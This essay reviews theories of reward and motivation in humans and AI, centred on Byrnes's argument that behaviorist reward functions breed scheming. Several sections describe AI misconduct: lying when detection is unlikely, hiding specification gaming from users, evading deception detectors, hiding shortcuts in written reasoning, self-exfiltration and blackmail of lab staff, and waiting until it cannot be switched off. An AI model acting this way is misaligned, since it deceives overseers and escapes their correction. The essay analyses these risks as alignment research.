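George Ainslie explains long-term goals differently. He proposes that people can create reward for themselves through memory, fantasy and thoughts of the future. If so, the student could enjoy picturing herself in an operating theatre without imagining anyone admiring her. Ainslie then has to explain why she studies instead of just daydreaming. Byrnes faces the same question about imagined approval, and answers that it is much less rewarding than real approval.

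The psychologist Howard Rachlin emphasises commitment to a pattern of behaviour. On any given evening, the student may prefer a party to her chemistry notes, and if she decides one evening at a time, she may never study. She does better if she commits to studying regularly and refuses to reconsider each night. Rachlin thinks people learn altruism in the same way, without a special inherited mechanism. His account helps explain how the student sticks to her plan, but not why she chose medicine.

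In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield describe a more general problem they call the *reward paradox*. Nature doesn't award points the way a video game does. An animal that eats an apple gets a taste and has to work out how good that is. Evolution may have built in the answer for hunger and tiredness. But a hamburger may be worth little to someone nervous about an exam or to a committed vegetarian, and people work hard to finish puzzles when finishing seems to be the only reward.

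Their solution is that people learn new set points, for things like financial stability and moral worth, and find it rewarding to move towards them. This extends the control account of hunger and thirst to goals that don't correspond to any drive. They propose that a person tries to reduce whichever gap is largest. If the student is 6 units short of the qualifications she wants and 2 units short of the friendships she wants, she should study until the two gaps are equal.

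Learned set points would explain how a goal can produce its own rewards, but not where the goal came from. For example, they wouldn't explain why the student's brain set a target for qualifications rather than for the number of dollar bills she has ironed. If the cause was her parents' admiration, Byrnes can trace the target back to an innate drive.

*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes two ways people could acquire new ends, meaning things they value for their own sake. One is *conditioned reinforcement*, in which something that regularly comes before a reward becomes rewarding itself. In a 2005 experiment, rats learned that a cue came before sugar water. The researchers then gave them sugar water with a chemical that made them ill, so they no longer wanted the sugar water. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. Rigoli concludes that they had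 come to value the cue for its own sake.

The cue stayed attractive after the sugar water had become unappealing, so this is a small test of what Slote's behaviourists denied. But it doesn't show that the rats' reward function had changed. Their brains could have stored a value for the cue during training and not yet corrected it. In that case the rats would eventually lose interest, whereas they would keep working for the cue indefinitely if it had become a reward.

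Rigoli suggests that conditioned reinforcement evolved because it simplifies decisions. With three options at each of ten steps, the student would have to compare 59,049 paths to plan to the end. If she values passing chemistry for itself, and that comes after four steps, she only has to compare 81.

The other process is *imitative incentive learning*, in which someone adopts another person's ends. Rigoli thinks it may have evolved because it helps people cooperate and make better use of what others have learned. The student might want to be a doctor because she grew up watching her aunt work towards becoming one. As with the teenager who copies the people around her, this counts against Byrnes only if the copying needs no reward. Even if it does need reward, the student may still want to be a doctor for its own sake.

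### Reward as evidence of value

In ordinary RL, reward is both what the agent tries to maximise and the information it learns from. In his 2026 slides, de Font Reaulx proposes separating these roles. The agent tries to maximise a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and each reward signal is only an observation of it. Just as cooling a thermometer doesn't lower a patient's fever, raising the reward signal without raising basic value wouldn't achieve the agent's aim.

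Suppose an agent tries a new food. Before tasting it, its best guess of the food's value is 0, with a variance of 1, which measures its uncertainty. It then receives a reward signal of 4. If the errors in the signal follow a bell curve centred on 0, the best new estimate is:

estimate = old guess + [old variance / (old variance + noise variance)] × (signal − old guess)

If the signal's noise also has a variance of 1, the estimate is 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2. If the noise variance is 9, the estimate is 0 + 1/10 × 4 = 0.4, because the agent gives a noisier signal less weight. In ordinary RL, the signal is always right, so there is no noise and the estimate is 4.

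An agent like this can change its values without receiving any new reward. In an example from the slides, someone wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. The agent also has less reason to tamper with its reward signal, since tampering would only make its evidence worse. It has some reason to avoid drastic, irreversible actions, because it might later learn that what it valued wasn't valuable.

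The protection against tampering is limited, though. Suppose a drug produces a signal of 4 every time, whatever its real value, and the agent assumes that the errors are independent with a variance of 9. The agent's estimate of the drug's value is 0.4 after one dose and 3.64 after 91. The agent is protected only if it already knows that the drug distorts the signal, which it can't learn from the signal alone.

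The proposal is closely related to *cooperative inverse RL*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 and which the slides cite. In cooperative inverse RL, a robot and a person work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to infer it from what she does. If she always makes tea and never coffee, the robot should probably make tea. Her choices are evidence of a hidden value, as reward signals are in de Font Reaulx's proposal. The main difference is that in cooperative inverse RL, the hidden value belongs to someone else.

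In a discussion of the evidential idea, Byrnes objected that a reward function is whatever fills a particular slot in an RL algorithm, and that how the trained agent relates to it is a computer science question whose answer depends on the algorithm. He asked for an example of an algorithm in which reward is only evidence. The idea's defender couldn't name a well-known one, but thought some existing methods could be adapted and pointed to cooperative inverse RL as a related method. This is a fair answer, since the formula above is easy to program, but it doesn't show that any brain uses the formula.

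Byrnes also complains that mathematical proposals for an AI's motives usually skip the problem of finding the right concepts inside a system that has learned everything from scratch. This applies to cooperative inverse RL too. A robot can't infer what a person wants until something in its code or training has picked out which part of its world model represents the person and which part represents her desires.

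Byrnes also thinks that people's attitudes to their innate drives fit neither view of reward. A man who has decided to quit smoking regards the pleasure of a cigarette neither as his goal nor as evidence that smoking is good for him, yet he may want a cigarette badly. A defender of the evidential view could say that he has learned to distrust the signal, but then he should hardly want one. With a noise variance of 99, for example, a signal of 4 would raise his estimate only to 0.04.

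## How the definition changes the debate about reward functions

Humans are the best available example of intelligent agents that often care about one another. How people come to care determines whether this example can help a programmer write a reward function.

### What human decency shows

Byrnes thinks the human example helps a lot. People can do science and run companies, and most of them also feel compassion. If a reward function in the brain is responsible for both, then at least one reward function can produce agents that are capable and kind. This would be an *existence proof*, which shows that such a reward function exists but not how to find it. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes suggests from this that a suitable reward function for powerful AI probably exists, though he says nobody knows what it is.

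The proof works only if human motivation is reinforcement learning in the broad sense and the rewards are innate. Other explanations of decency lead to different conclusions.

| Where people's decency comes from | What it shows about reward functions |
|---|---|
| Innate rewards train it | At least one reward function can produce it, given a human brain, body and upbringing |
| People acquire new ends, which then act as rewards | A fixed reward function may not be enough, and a designer may also have to copy the way people acquire ends |
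| People learn it by predicting and copying others, without reward | Nothing |
| Unknown, but some reward function fits decent behaviour after the fact | Nothing, because one fits any behaviour |

Suppose a girl grows up honest only because her brain learned to predict what the honest people around her would do, and to do the same. A programmer could learn something from her honesty about what to put in an AI's training data, but nothing about what to put in its reward function.

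Even if Byrnes is right about people, they are limited evidence about AI. The brain doesn't run RL in the narrow sense, so a reward function that works in a child might fail in a program that learns differently. Byrnes also accepts that kindness may depend on growing up in a human body, among other people, at human speed. Most people have also never had the chance to take over the world. They learned to be decent among neighbours who could retaliate or call the police, so their behaviour is weak evidence about how an agent with the same drives would behave if nobody could stop it.

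Byrnes also uses people to argue that intelligence doesn't automatically produce kindness. He estimates that over 95% of people have innate social drives. The others include clever sociopaths, who can work out what people think and feel without caring about them. In his example, someone sees Ahmed wait in a queue and then get ice cream. A person without social drives learns that the queue leads to ice cream, and will join it only if she wants some. Most people also feel a slight pull to do what Ahmed does, especially if they like him. If Byrnes is right that this pull comes from an innate reward, a programmer who leaves out that reward shouldn't expect the pull to appear by itself.

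A safe AI might not need human motives. It could, for example, refuse to do certain things. But *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that less human-like motives make it harder to ensure an AI behaves safely in new situations.

### Rewards from the world and the user

David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a different source of reward in their 2025 preprint "Welcome to the Era of Experience", which Byrnes quotes at length. They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience instead of from human text. They point out that many measurable quantities in the world could serve as rewards for these agents, including profits, exam results and energy use.

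An agent that pursued only one of these would be hard to direct, so they suggest a reward function that adapts to the user. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and output a single number. That number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps if a user asked to get fitter, or on exam results if she asked to learn Spanish. She could also say how satisfied she was, and the system would use her answers to change how it combined the measurements. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning.

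Silver said in a podcast that this might prevent the famous scenario in which an AI told to make paperclips covers the world with them. Once the paperclips upset people, people's distress would change the reward. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers.

Byrnes replies that the proposal invites *specification gaming*, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not want. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an RL agent learned to spin in circles because this scored more than finishing the race. A fitness agent could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker or drug her to make her sleep longer, and the Spanish tutor could bribe the examiner.

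Suppose the fitness agent gets 1 point for every 1,000 steps. Coaching the user earns it 8 points a day, and putting her tracker on a paint shaker earns it 80. If she finds the tracker there, she will complain, and the system can give less weight to steps. This is the kind of correction Silver has in mind, and it should work. But if the agent hides the paint shaker and shows her an encouraging graph, she may report being delighted. Her feedback corrects only the failures she notices, and it gives the agent a reason to hide the others.

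Byrnes imagines the adjustable reward function as a machine with 100 dials, one for each measurement. If every setting would give a powerful agent a reason to do harm, a clever way of turning the dials doesn't help. He calls this a "100-dimensional snake pit". He challenges readers to write down a reward function so that he can show how an agent would game it. This doesn't prove that every setting is bad, but Silver and Sutton, who propose building the agent, give no reason to think that a good setting exists.

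A better reward function wouldn't remove the risk of *goal misgeneralization*, in which the goal an agent has learned stops matching its reward function in new situations. If reward always came just after an exam, the tutor might learn to want its user to sit exams, whether or not she learned any Spanish.

Engineers already deal with both problems by watching what an agent does, switching it off if it misbehaves, and changing the reward or the training. Byrnes agrees that this works today, but he expects it to fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction. Such an agent could behave well until nobody was able to switch it off.

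### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

Byrnes thinks RL agents tend to be ruthless, yet on his view humans are RL agents and most humans aren't ruthless. He attributes the difference to the type of reward function. A *behaviorist* reward function depends only on an agent's outward actions and their effects, not its thoughts. Examples are a game score and a program that reads a chatbot's answer and rates it. He thinks human social drives are different because a thought alone can trigger them.

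In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that behaviorist rewards will eventually produce agents that pretend to cooperate while secretly looking for chances to do terrible things. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People will never notice every broken rule, and a behaviorist reward function can't punish what leaves no visible sign.
2. RL tends to produce agents that score well on the reward function they actually have.
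3. An agent that breaks rules only when nobody will notice scores higher than one that never breaks them.
4. Training therefore produces an agent that likes breaking rules undetected.
5. A capable planner will extend this liking to opportunities much bigger than any it met in training.

The opportunity that worries Byrnes most is for an AI to secretly copy itself onto the internet. The copy could earn money, hire experts or blackmail the laboratory's staff, so it would be useful for almost any goal. He claims that the AI would *want* to do this if it could get away with it, not that it would get the chance. He compares the AI to a child who enjoys climbing trees and says he'd like to go to space. It is very hard to stop the child from wanting to go, even though it is easy to keep him out of a rocket.

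The arithmetic of a single lie shows why detection matters so much. Suppose a lie earns an agent 10 if nobody notices and −100 if somebody does, while telling the truth earns 0. If p is the chance that somebody notices, then:

expected reward for lying = 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p

Lying has a positive expected value whenever p, the chance of detection, is below 1/11, or about 9%. The expected value is 4.5 when p is 5% and −12 when p is 20%.

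Catching 20% of lies may not be enough if the programmers catch some kinds of lies more often than others. Suppose they catch 40% of lies about money and none about how long a task took. An agent that lied equally about both would lose 12 per lie on average, and so would learn to stop. An agent that could tell the two apart would lie only about time, and would gain 10 per lie. A larger penalty wouldn't change this, because the agent would never be caught.

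Something similar can happen with people. Byrnes mentions psychologists who tried to teach sociopaths to care about others and apparently taught them to fake empathy better. The psychologists could respond only to what the sociopaths said and did, so they could not tell convincing fakery from real progress.

### Objections to the argument

Programmers could respond by setting traps, giving an AI fake chances to misbehave and punishing it for taking them, to try to make it dislike misbehaving. Byrnes compares the AI to a prisoner whom guards have caught and punished for several escape attempts. The punishments taught him which escapes fail, but not that freedom is bad, so if a riot later leaves the guards dead and the front door open, he won't wait in his cell for the police.

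Comparing the AI to a prisoner is a little unfair, because the prisoner wanted to be free before anyone punished him. An AI that has never got away with anything might not have a similar wish. But Byrnes's argument only requires that the AI has got away with a few small things, which seems likely in a long training run.

Another response is that "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", so a learner might settle on the simpler rule. Byrnes answers that RL agents easily learn exceptions that bring more reward. An agent playing Pac-Man, for instance, can learn to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue. This is a good reply when the learner has enough experience to learn the exception, which is less likely if undetected rule-breaking is very rare.

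One commenter accused Byrnes of assuming that the AI under training has perfect abilities while the AIs that help people monitor it are full of flaws. The commenter argued that the monitors don't have to catch everything, as long as the agent can't systematically exploit their mistakes. In the example above, monitors who missed 20% of lies at random would leave every lie with an 80% chance of detection, so no lie would be worth telling. Byrnes accepted that such monitors might keep an agent from going very far wrong, but thought it would still come to want to avoid getting caught. The commenter seems to have the better argument when the misses are random, and Byrnes when the agent can predict them.

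The same critic pointed out that training rewards an agent only for results within some limited time. If a task lasts an hour, seizing power over several years earns nothing extra. Some researchers want to enforce this limit with a method called MONA, which trains an agent on short-term results while a person judges whether each step makes sense in the longer run. Byrnes replied that an agent can plan further ahead than the length of its training tasks. His ten-year-old son, for example, has a 30-year career plan. Another commenter expected the tasks to grow to a year or more, because companies will want AIs that can manage long projects. The critic concluded that Byrnes should say that scheming might happen, not that behaviorist rewards are doomed to produce it. That seems fair, since his argument describes which strategies training favours, and RL doesn't always find the one that scores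 best.

Another proposal in the comments is to make the agent pessimistic about anything uncertain. The agent could subtract five standard deviations from its estimate of each plan's value. A strange plan with an estimated value of 100 and a standard deviation of 25 would then count as 100 − 125 = −25, and a familiar plan with an estimate of 40 and a standard deviation of 2 would count as 30. This would discourage strange plans, and the agent could still look for safe ways to learn more about them. But it wouldn't discourage familiar lies, because an agent that has told the same lie a hundred times and received a reward of 10 each time is almost certain of the reward for telling it again.

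### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Now suppose the programmers build a detector that reads the agent's internal activity, and they subtract 15 whenever it recognises a plan to deceive, whether or not anyone notices the lie. If the detector never misses, a lie with no risk of discovery is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the agent has no reason to tell it. If the detector recognises only a fraction q of deceptive plans, then:

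expected reward for lying = 10 − 110p − 15q

If people notice almost no lies (p close to zero), the detector has to recognise more than two thirds of deceptive plans to make lying unprofitable, but if they notice 5% of lies, it needs to recognise only a little over 30%.

If the programmers raised the penalty to 150, a detector that recognised 7% of deceptive plans would be enough. But the agent would also lose 150 for each false alarm, and false alarms are likely, because an agent has to think about deception for many innocent reasons, such as warning someone about a scam. An agent penalised for this might learn not to think about scams.

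Some RL agents already get rewards that depend on their internal states. A *curiosity* reward is given to an agent for finding things that are new to it or that it failed to predict. Two agents can do exactly the same things in the same room, and only the one that has never been there gets the reward. Their outward behavior is identical, so the reward isn't behaviorist. Curiosity rewards helped researchers with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent has to explore for a long time before it scores.

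Curiosity shows that programmers can write rewards of this kind, but it is an unusually easy case. The agent already computes the gap between what it predicted and what it observed, so the reward function only has to use that number. A reward that depended on the concept of deception would be harder to write, because programmers would first have to find that concept inside a network that learned all its concepts for itself. Byrnes also thinks that curiosity makes an AI harder to align, since it gives the agent another goal unrelated to human welfare. A reward that depends on thoughts is therefore safer only if it depends on the right ones.

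A commenter raised a more serious objection, that Byrnes's argument seems to apply to any imperfect detector of thoughts. The calculation above treats q as fixed, but training could lower it, because deceptive plans that the detector misses get more reward than those it recognises and so tend to become more common. People do something similar when they tell themselves that a lie is only tact. Byrnes partly agreed, and admits he hasn't explained exactly how the argument fails for the right sort of reward function. In *Self-dialogue* (2025), a longer version of the argument, he writes that he had long felt confused about whether behaviorist rewards would make brain-like AGI scheme.

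### What happened when Google penalised written reasoning

Modern language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to this reasoning. The training run was small and wasn't part of any model that Google released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, drew attention to the figures:

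- The model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often by the end of training.
- Signs of shortcuts in its actual solutions became 26% *more* common.
- The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the other run.

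To combine the figures roughly, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. The number it took silently would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to about 80. Most shortcuts still left some trace in the reasoning, but someone counting suspicious words would have thought the problem had more than halved.

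The result is a reason for caution about rewarding or punishing thoughts, but it doesn't directly test Byrnes's idea. Written reasoning is part of a model's output, like its answers, and a model can stop writing about a shortcut and still take it. A penalty on the text is therefore closer to a behaviorist reward than it looks.

A detector that read the network's internal activity might be harder to fool, because the network can't take a shortcut without some internal trace of it. But if training adjusts the part of the network that the detector reads, it could move the trace elsewhere. The brain may be better protected because, on Byrnes's account, much of what people know comes from learning to predict the world, while reward changes what they want. Punishing a boy for thinking about theft wouldn't erase his concept of theft, since he needs it to understand what other people do. But it could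 still teach him to avoid the thought, or to call theft borrowing.

Researchers could test this more directly by training a model with a penalty from one detector of its internal activity and keeping a second detector, built differently, out of training. If both detectors and a careful check of the model's work showed fewer shortcuts, the penalty would have changed what the model did. If only the first detector showed fewer, the model would have learned to evade it.

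### Do language models fall under the argument?

Byrnes's argument is mainly about AIs that work like brains. Language models learn in a different order. They first learn to imitate, by predicting human text and then copying selected examples of good answers, and RL comes afterwards. In *RL from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward comes from a program that has learned which answers people prefer. In *RL from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Both kinds of reward are normally behaviorist.

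The widest definition of RL counts mental actions, so it includes learning to predict text. If every kind of RL made agents ruthless, a model that had only learned to predict text should be ruthless, and Byrnes doesn't think it is. So he needs a narrower definition, such as his own three conditions, which exclude imitation.

Byrnes argues in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) that imitation gives language models most of their abilities and most of their niceness. A model that imitates people will tend to behave like people, who are rarely ruthless all the time. It can still behave badly, as the Bing chatbot Sydney did when it threatened users in 2023. Byrnes says Sydney had no RL training, and he thinks it went wrong in a very human way. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works against this niceness by rewarding whatever passes the check,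 so he expects the niceness to become increasingly diluted as companies use more RLVR.

He compares the contributions of imitation and RL using invented numbers. Suppose an untrained network has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of solving some problem. Imitation raises the chance to 0.1%, and RL then raises it to 90%. If we count each doubling of the chance as one bit, imitation contributed about 322 bits and RL about 10. RL's contribution is much smaller in bits, but it turns a model that almost never solves the problem into one that usually does.

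Byrnes uses similar reasoning to answer a paper that reports RL-trained models solving problems that the original models never solved. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If RL raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed about 36% of the time, even though it could already do every step some of the time before RL. Byrnes grants that much of his evidence comes from older, open models, so it may understate what RL does in the newest ones.

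His critics reply that the number of bits learned is a poor measure of what matters for safety. A model needs some information to learn which pastry a bakery is famous for and some to acquire a goal, but only the goal could make it dangerous. The critics are right, since swapping two numbers in AlphaZero's reward function can reverse what the program tries to do. One critic thought more RL could produce either a ruthless agent with a few leftover human habits or an enthusiastic, human-like agent with some ruthless instincts it doesn't endorse. Byrnes called this view of language models very reasonable.

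He did resist the suggestion that imitation supplies only facts. A model trained on a lot of human text will continue "I'm cold" with something about putting on a coat. Once it can operate tools, the same kind of prediction can lead it to turn up the heating. Its goal would come from human examples and not from any reward.

In 2025, Byrnes gave two reasons why RLHF hadn't produced schemers. First, most of a language model's abilities came from elsewhere, and engineers limited how far RLHF could change the model. Without that limit, a weak RL algorithm might exploit a flaw in its reward by writing "bean bean bean" repeatedly, which is harmless. Second, RLHF rewarded fairly short pieces of work, so it did little to encourage long-term planning. He was less confident about RLVR, since models trained with it had already lied and cheated. Both reasons weaken as companies use RL to teach longer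 and harder tasks.

*RL in Name Only?* questions whether the RL that companies apply to language models should be called RL. Researchers usually define the model's state as the text so far and its action as the next piece of text. Each new state is the old one with the latest action added, so there is no unpredictable world to learn about. The paper argues that assumptions like this reduce the problem to a special case that hardly needs RL methods.

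That complaint about the label is reasonable, but it doesn't make the training safer. Suppose engineers dropped the RL algorithm, kept only the programs that passed an automatic test, and trained the model to imitate them. If some of those programs had passed by cheating, the model would learn to cheat. Byrnes's argument depends on whether training strengthens rule-breaking that nobody notices.

Companies could test whether more RLVR dilutes niceness by training several copies of one pretrained model with different amounts of RLVR. Byrnes should expect the copies with more RLVR to take more shortcuts when they believe nobody will notice, even on kinds of tasks they weren't trained on. If they cheated more only on tasks whose tests had rewarded cheating, the damage would be narrower than he fears, and engineers could fix much of it by writing better tests.

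## Building social rewards into artificial agents

If Byrnes is right, a reward that depends only on behaviour teaches an agent what it can get away with, so a programmer who wants a kind agent needs a different reward. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, from July 2026, is his most detailed attempt to describe one. In his scenario, a team has built an AGI that learns the way a brain does, and it lies and cheats whenever this is to its advantage. Other teams are at most a year or two behind, and the programmers ask him what to write in the reward function.

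He thinks the reward function is by far the programmers' best chance to influence what the AGI wants. He starts from human social drives but doesn't have a finished answer.

### Which drives to keep

Byrnes would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and drop the two drives that apply to enemies, Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward. On his account, whether someone finds another person's pain punishing or rewarding depends on how much they like that person. A programmer could therefore remove both drives by never letting the agent's liking for anyone fall below zero, so that it could be indifferent to someone but never enjoy their pain.

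Byrnes worries that an agent without spite might misunderstand people. In his model, people work out what others feel by briefly activating their own version of the feeling, so an agent that can't feel spite might misread a spiteful person. He suggests giving the agent a very weak form of spite, giving it spite only during training, or finding a workaround that the brain doesn't use. He isn't worried that an agent without spite would let bullies win, since it could oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims.

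He would also leave out play, lust, loneliness and the wish to be feared, because he sees no use for them in making AI safe. He says the same about love, although people often say that an AGI should love humanity. He thinks the engineering behind love for one's companions is much like that behind sympathy and approval.

To build the two drives, programmers would need the AGI to have concepts of human emotions that they can connect to its reward function. Byrnes leans towards letting it watch a lot of video of people, then finding and labelling the concepts that form in its network. The AGI must also use these concepts when it thinks about a person, so it needs detectors for faces and voices, which engineers can already build.

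Finally, those thoughts have to trigger reward. Video is enough for sympathy, but approval requires live conversation, because the people in a video aren't thinking about the AGI. For example, the AGI gets a reward when it solves someone's problem and the person says "great!" Byrnes notes that the programmers could even use a video classifier to choose whom the AGI admires.

### Why sympathy needs a check

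Sympathy Reward depends on how people feel, not on whether they agreed to what made them feel that way. Suppose ordinary life gives each person a pleasure of 3 and a heroin drip gives 10. An AGI with only this drive, looking after 100 people, would get a reward of 300 by leaving them alone and 1,000 by strapping them to tables with heroin drips. A more powerful AGI might replace people with *hedonium*, hypothetical matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes says this wouldn't be the worst possible future, but he thinks the vast majority of people would reject it.

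Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this, just as it discourages people from slipping an antidepressant into a friend's drink. With experience, the AGI should come to take pride in being honest, following norms and respecting people's wishes. The resulting desires are about how to act, while sympathy mostly produces *consequentialist* desires, which are about how the world ends up. A desire about how to act can lead the AGI to reject a plan no matter how good its results would be.

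Byrnes argues that the right balance must exist. If Sympathy Reward were overwhelmingly strong, the AGI would resort to the heroin, and if the reward were negligible, it would have no effect. Some strength in between should therefore influence the AGI without overriding everything else. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive.

The right strength for shame may depend on how many people an action affects. Suppose drugging a man against his will raises his pleasure by 7, and the AGI's shame at doing it is 20. The AGI leaves him alone. But drugging 1,000 people raises total pleasure by 7,000, and if the shame is still 20, the AGI will go ahead. If it feels ashamed before each of them separately, the shame is 20,000 and the AGI won't. The balance therefore holds only if shame grows about as fast as sympathy does with the number of people wronged. Human shame doesn't seem to grow that fast,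 but neither does human sympathy, so human behavior is a poor guide to an agent that can add up pleasures accurately.

### Caring about the wrong beings

An AGI with these drives could still care about too few beings or too many. It might be as indifferent to humans as most humans are to bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears instead of on people. Human detectors for other people reliably respond to family members and ignore bacteria, but people differ on the cases in between, and some care about the feelings of flies.

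Byrnes replies that programmers can tune the detectors. His instinct is to make the AGI care about people specifically and to rely on people to want animals treated well. He adds that people generally want this when it requires no sacrifice, which leaves animals with little protection when it does.

Tuning the detectors would determine which beings the AGI cares about at first, but perhaps not later. Byrnes observes that someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to care about them because he read a blog post or because his friends care. People can also escape the discomfort of sympathy by deciding that a sufferer doesn't count. An AGI with Sympathy Reward could do the same, and might be better than people at finding reasons to do so.

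### Good conduct when nobody can catch the agent

Byrnes worries that Approval Reward keeps people honest only while they might get caught. If so, it would not restrain a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human. A superintelligence that wanted admiration could even brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more.

Byrnes offers his own honesty as evidence against this worry. He dreads being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't mind, yet he is hardly bothered when he annoys people by publicly disagreeing with them, as long as he is confident he's right. If he mainly feared disapproval, we would expect the opposite. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and that such pride could survive a huge imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way. This is weak evidence because it relies on one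 person's introspection, and he says he is more neurotic than most people.

Byrnes describes two ways pride could develop, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" path, Bob becomes one because people he admires love wine. In the "desire-first" path, Bob loves drinking wine, so he comes to admire other wine lovers and then to be proud of being one.

The person-first path is risky for an AGI. Suppose the programmers make the AGI admire a man called Hugh. Hugh looks pleased every time the AGI earns his approval, but the AGI may not have been honest every time. So it will probably learn to *seem* honest. This is also easier to learn, because Hugh's reactions depend directly on how the AGI comes across.

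Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first path. The programmers would make confusion unpleasant for the AGI and understanding pleasant, in the hope that it would come to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would study how to protect the world from dangerous AI and tell people what it found, even if they didn't want to hear it. He admits it resembles him. He says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but that every other plan he can think of seems worse.

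The step from liking the truth to sharing it is the least certain part. A con artist also wants to know the truth, because it helps him deceive people. Byrnes used to think that people share their interests partly because they wrongly assume that others have the same tastes, but a clever AGI would soon correct that false belief. He now suspects some kind of "cross-talk" between a person's thoughts about themselves and their thoughts about others, which might last, but he hasn't worked out how it operates.

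### When outcomes crowd out conduct

Even if an AGI had both kinds of desire, its desires about outcomes might determine its behavior in the long run. A commenter on another of Byrnes's essays describes a man whose fastest route to work goes through a passage that smells terrible. The smell deters him, but he doesn't want to keep being deterred, so he buys a mask. An AGI that wanted hedonium and disliked breaking norms might similarly change the norms over time until they allowed hedonium. It might not even do this deliberately, since human cultures change a lot without anyone planning it.

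Byrnes's optimistic reply is that this objection assumes the desires about conduct are short-sighted. An AGI that took pride in respecting people would notice and disapprove that it was shifting their opinions year after year. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, but a single dominant AGI could look ahead. He suggests that it might care about the story of its own life, including "what sort of force you are in the world", and that story would include both treating people well today and helping to bring about a good future.

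Byrnes's pessimistic side objects that desires about conduct were supposed to be safe because they weren't about the future, but now the AGI has to plan ahead to preserve them. People can do both, as when a recovering gambler refuses to bet today and also avoids moving next door to a casino. But an AGI's desires about conduct would sometimes conflict with its plans to preserve them, and nothing in the design guarantees which would win. Byrnes concludes that this failure is possible but not inevitable.

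### How long should reward go on reshaping desires?

A designer also has to decide when an agent's desires should stop changing. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes divides a brain-like AGI's learning into two processes. One updates its beliefs, as when someone learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other uses reward to update its desires, as when someone tries a new hobby, loves it and wants to do it again.

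The longer the second process runs, the better the agent's desires fit its reward function, including any mistakes in the function. Byrnes calls this *over-sculpting*, and it leads to specification gaming. Pausing the updates at some point would limit this, but it can cause *under-sculpting*, which leaves the agent with desires that don't suit new situations.

Suppose programmers find the concept of human flourishing in an AGI's network, make it strongly desirable and then stop all further changes to the AGI's desires. Human flourishing is a loose bundle of associations, which can conflict. For example, it may be unclear whether talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith would help him. A person who wasn't sure would imagine the case from several angles and notice how each one felt, which on Byrnes's account means consulting their innate social drives again. The AGI would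 have no such drives to consult, and what it ended up wanting might depend on accidents, such as the order in which it had learned things.

Byrnes explores the problem with an imaginary all-powerful being called Omega. On the first day, Omega offers him a button that would save 100,000 people from HIV but put a slightly annoying speck of dust in an alien's eye. The alien is so far away that he could never meet or hear from it, and nobody would ever know what he did. He presses the button. The offers get worse each day. By the tenth day, the button would vaporise a planet of billions of happy, peaceful aliens in return for a small bubble tea for his spouse, and he refuses to press it.

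An AGI with a behaviorist reward function might keep pressing. Suppose it initially assigns a value of −5 to secretly harming distant beings. Each time it does so, perhaps while exploring, it gets a reward of 1 and nothing bad happens to it. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate rises to −4.4 after the first time and is above zero after the eighteenth. For Byrnes, however, the thought of the dying aliens is itself unpleasant. If that thought has a reward of −5, each press gives him a total of 1 − 5 = −4, and his estimate will never rise above −4 however often he presses.

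This doesn't explain why he cares about beings that have no faces or voices. In 2025 he gave the same explanation as for the hidden spider, that the brain's predictor stops learning when the real thing is absent. He inferred that pausing some updates is part of what makes people decent. In the July 2026 notes he says that he overstated the connection. Pausing updates on its own produces phobias and excessive caution. His reward function protects the aliens because it responds to whether he believes they are happy. The two claims are compatible, since a pause can preserve a fear of spiders as well as it can preserve concern for aliens, and the reward function determines which of these a person has.

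Some commenters doubted that people are this decent. One guessed that at least 1 to 5% of people would keep pressing, and thought that policing and mutual dependence explain much of people's good behaviour. Another pointed out that for most of history people lived alongside slaves without objecting, and that few people today have moral objections to eating meat. Byrnes largely agreed. He said he was claiming only that such compassion exists, which is surprising for an RL agent. Indifference isn't surprising, and he doesn't care, for example, whether a tree has an odd or even number of leaves. Some compassionate people are enough to show that compassion is possible, but a programmer needs a reward function that works almost every time.

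The second commenter also argued that much of morality comes from culture and careful reasoning. Hardly anyone before the eighteenth century had utilitarian intuitions, for example, yet some people now feel them strongly. Byrnes answered that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, and that utilitarian movements draw on ordinary compassion. If the commenter is right, an artificial agent would need a good education as well as a good reward function.

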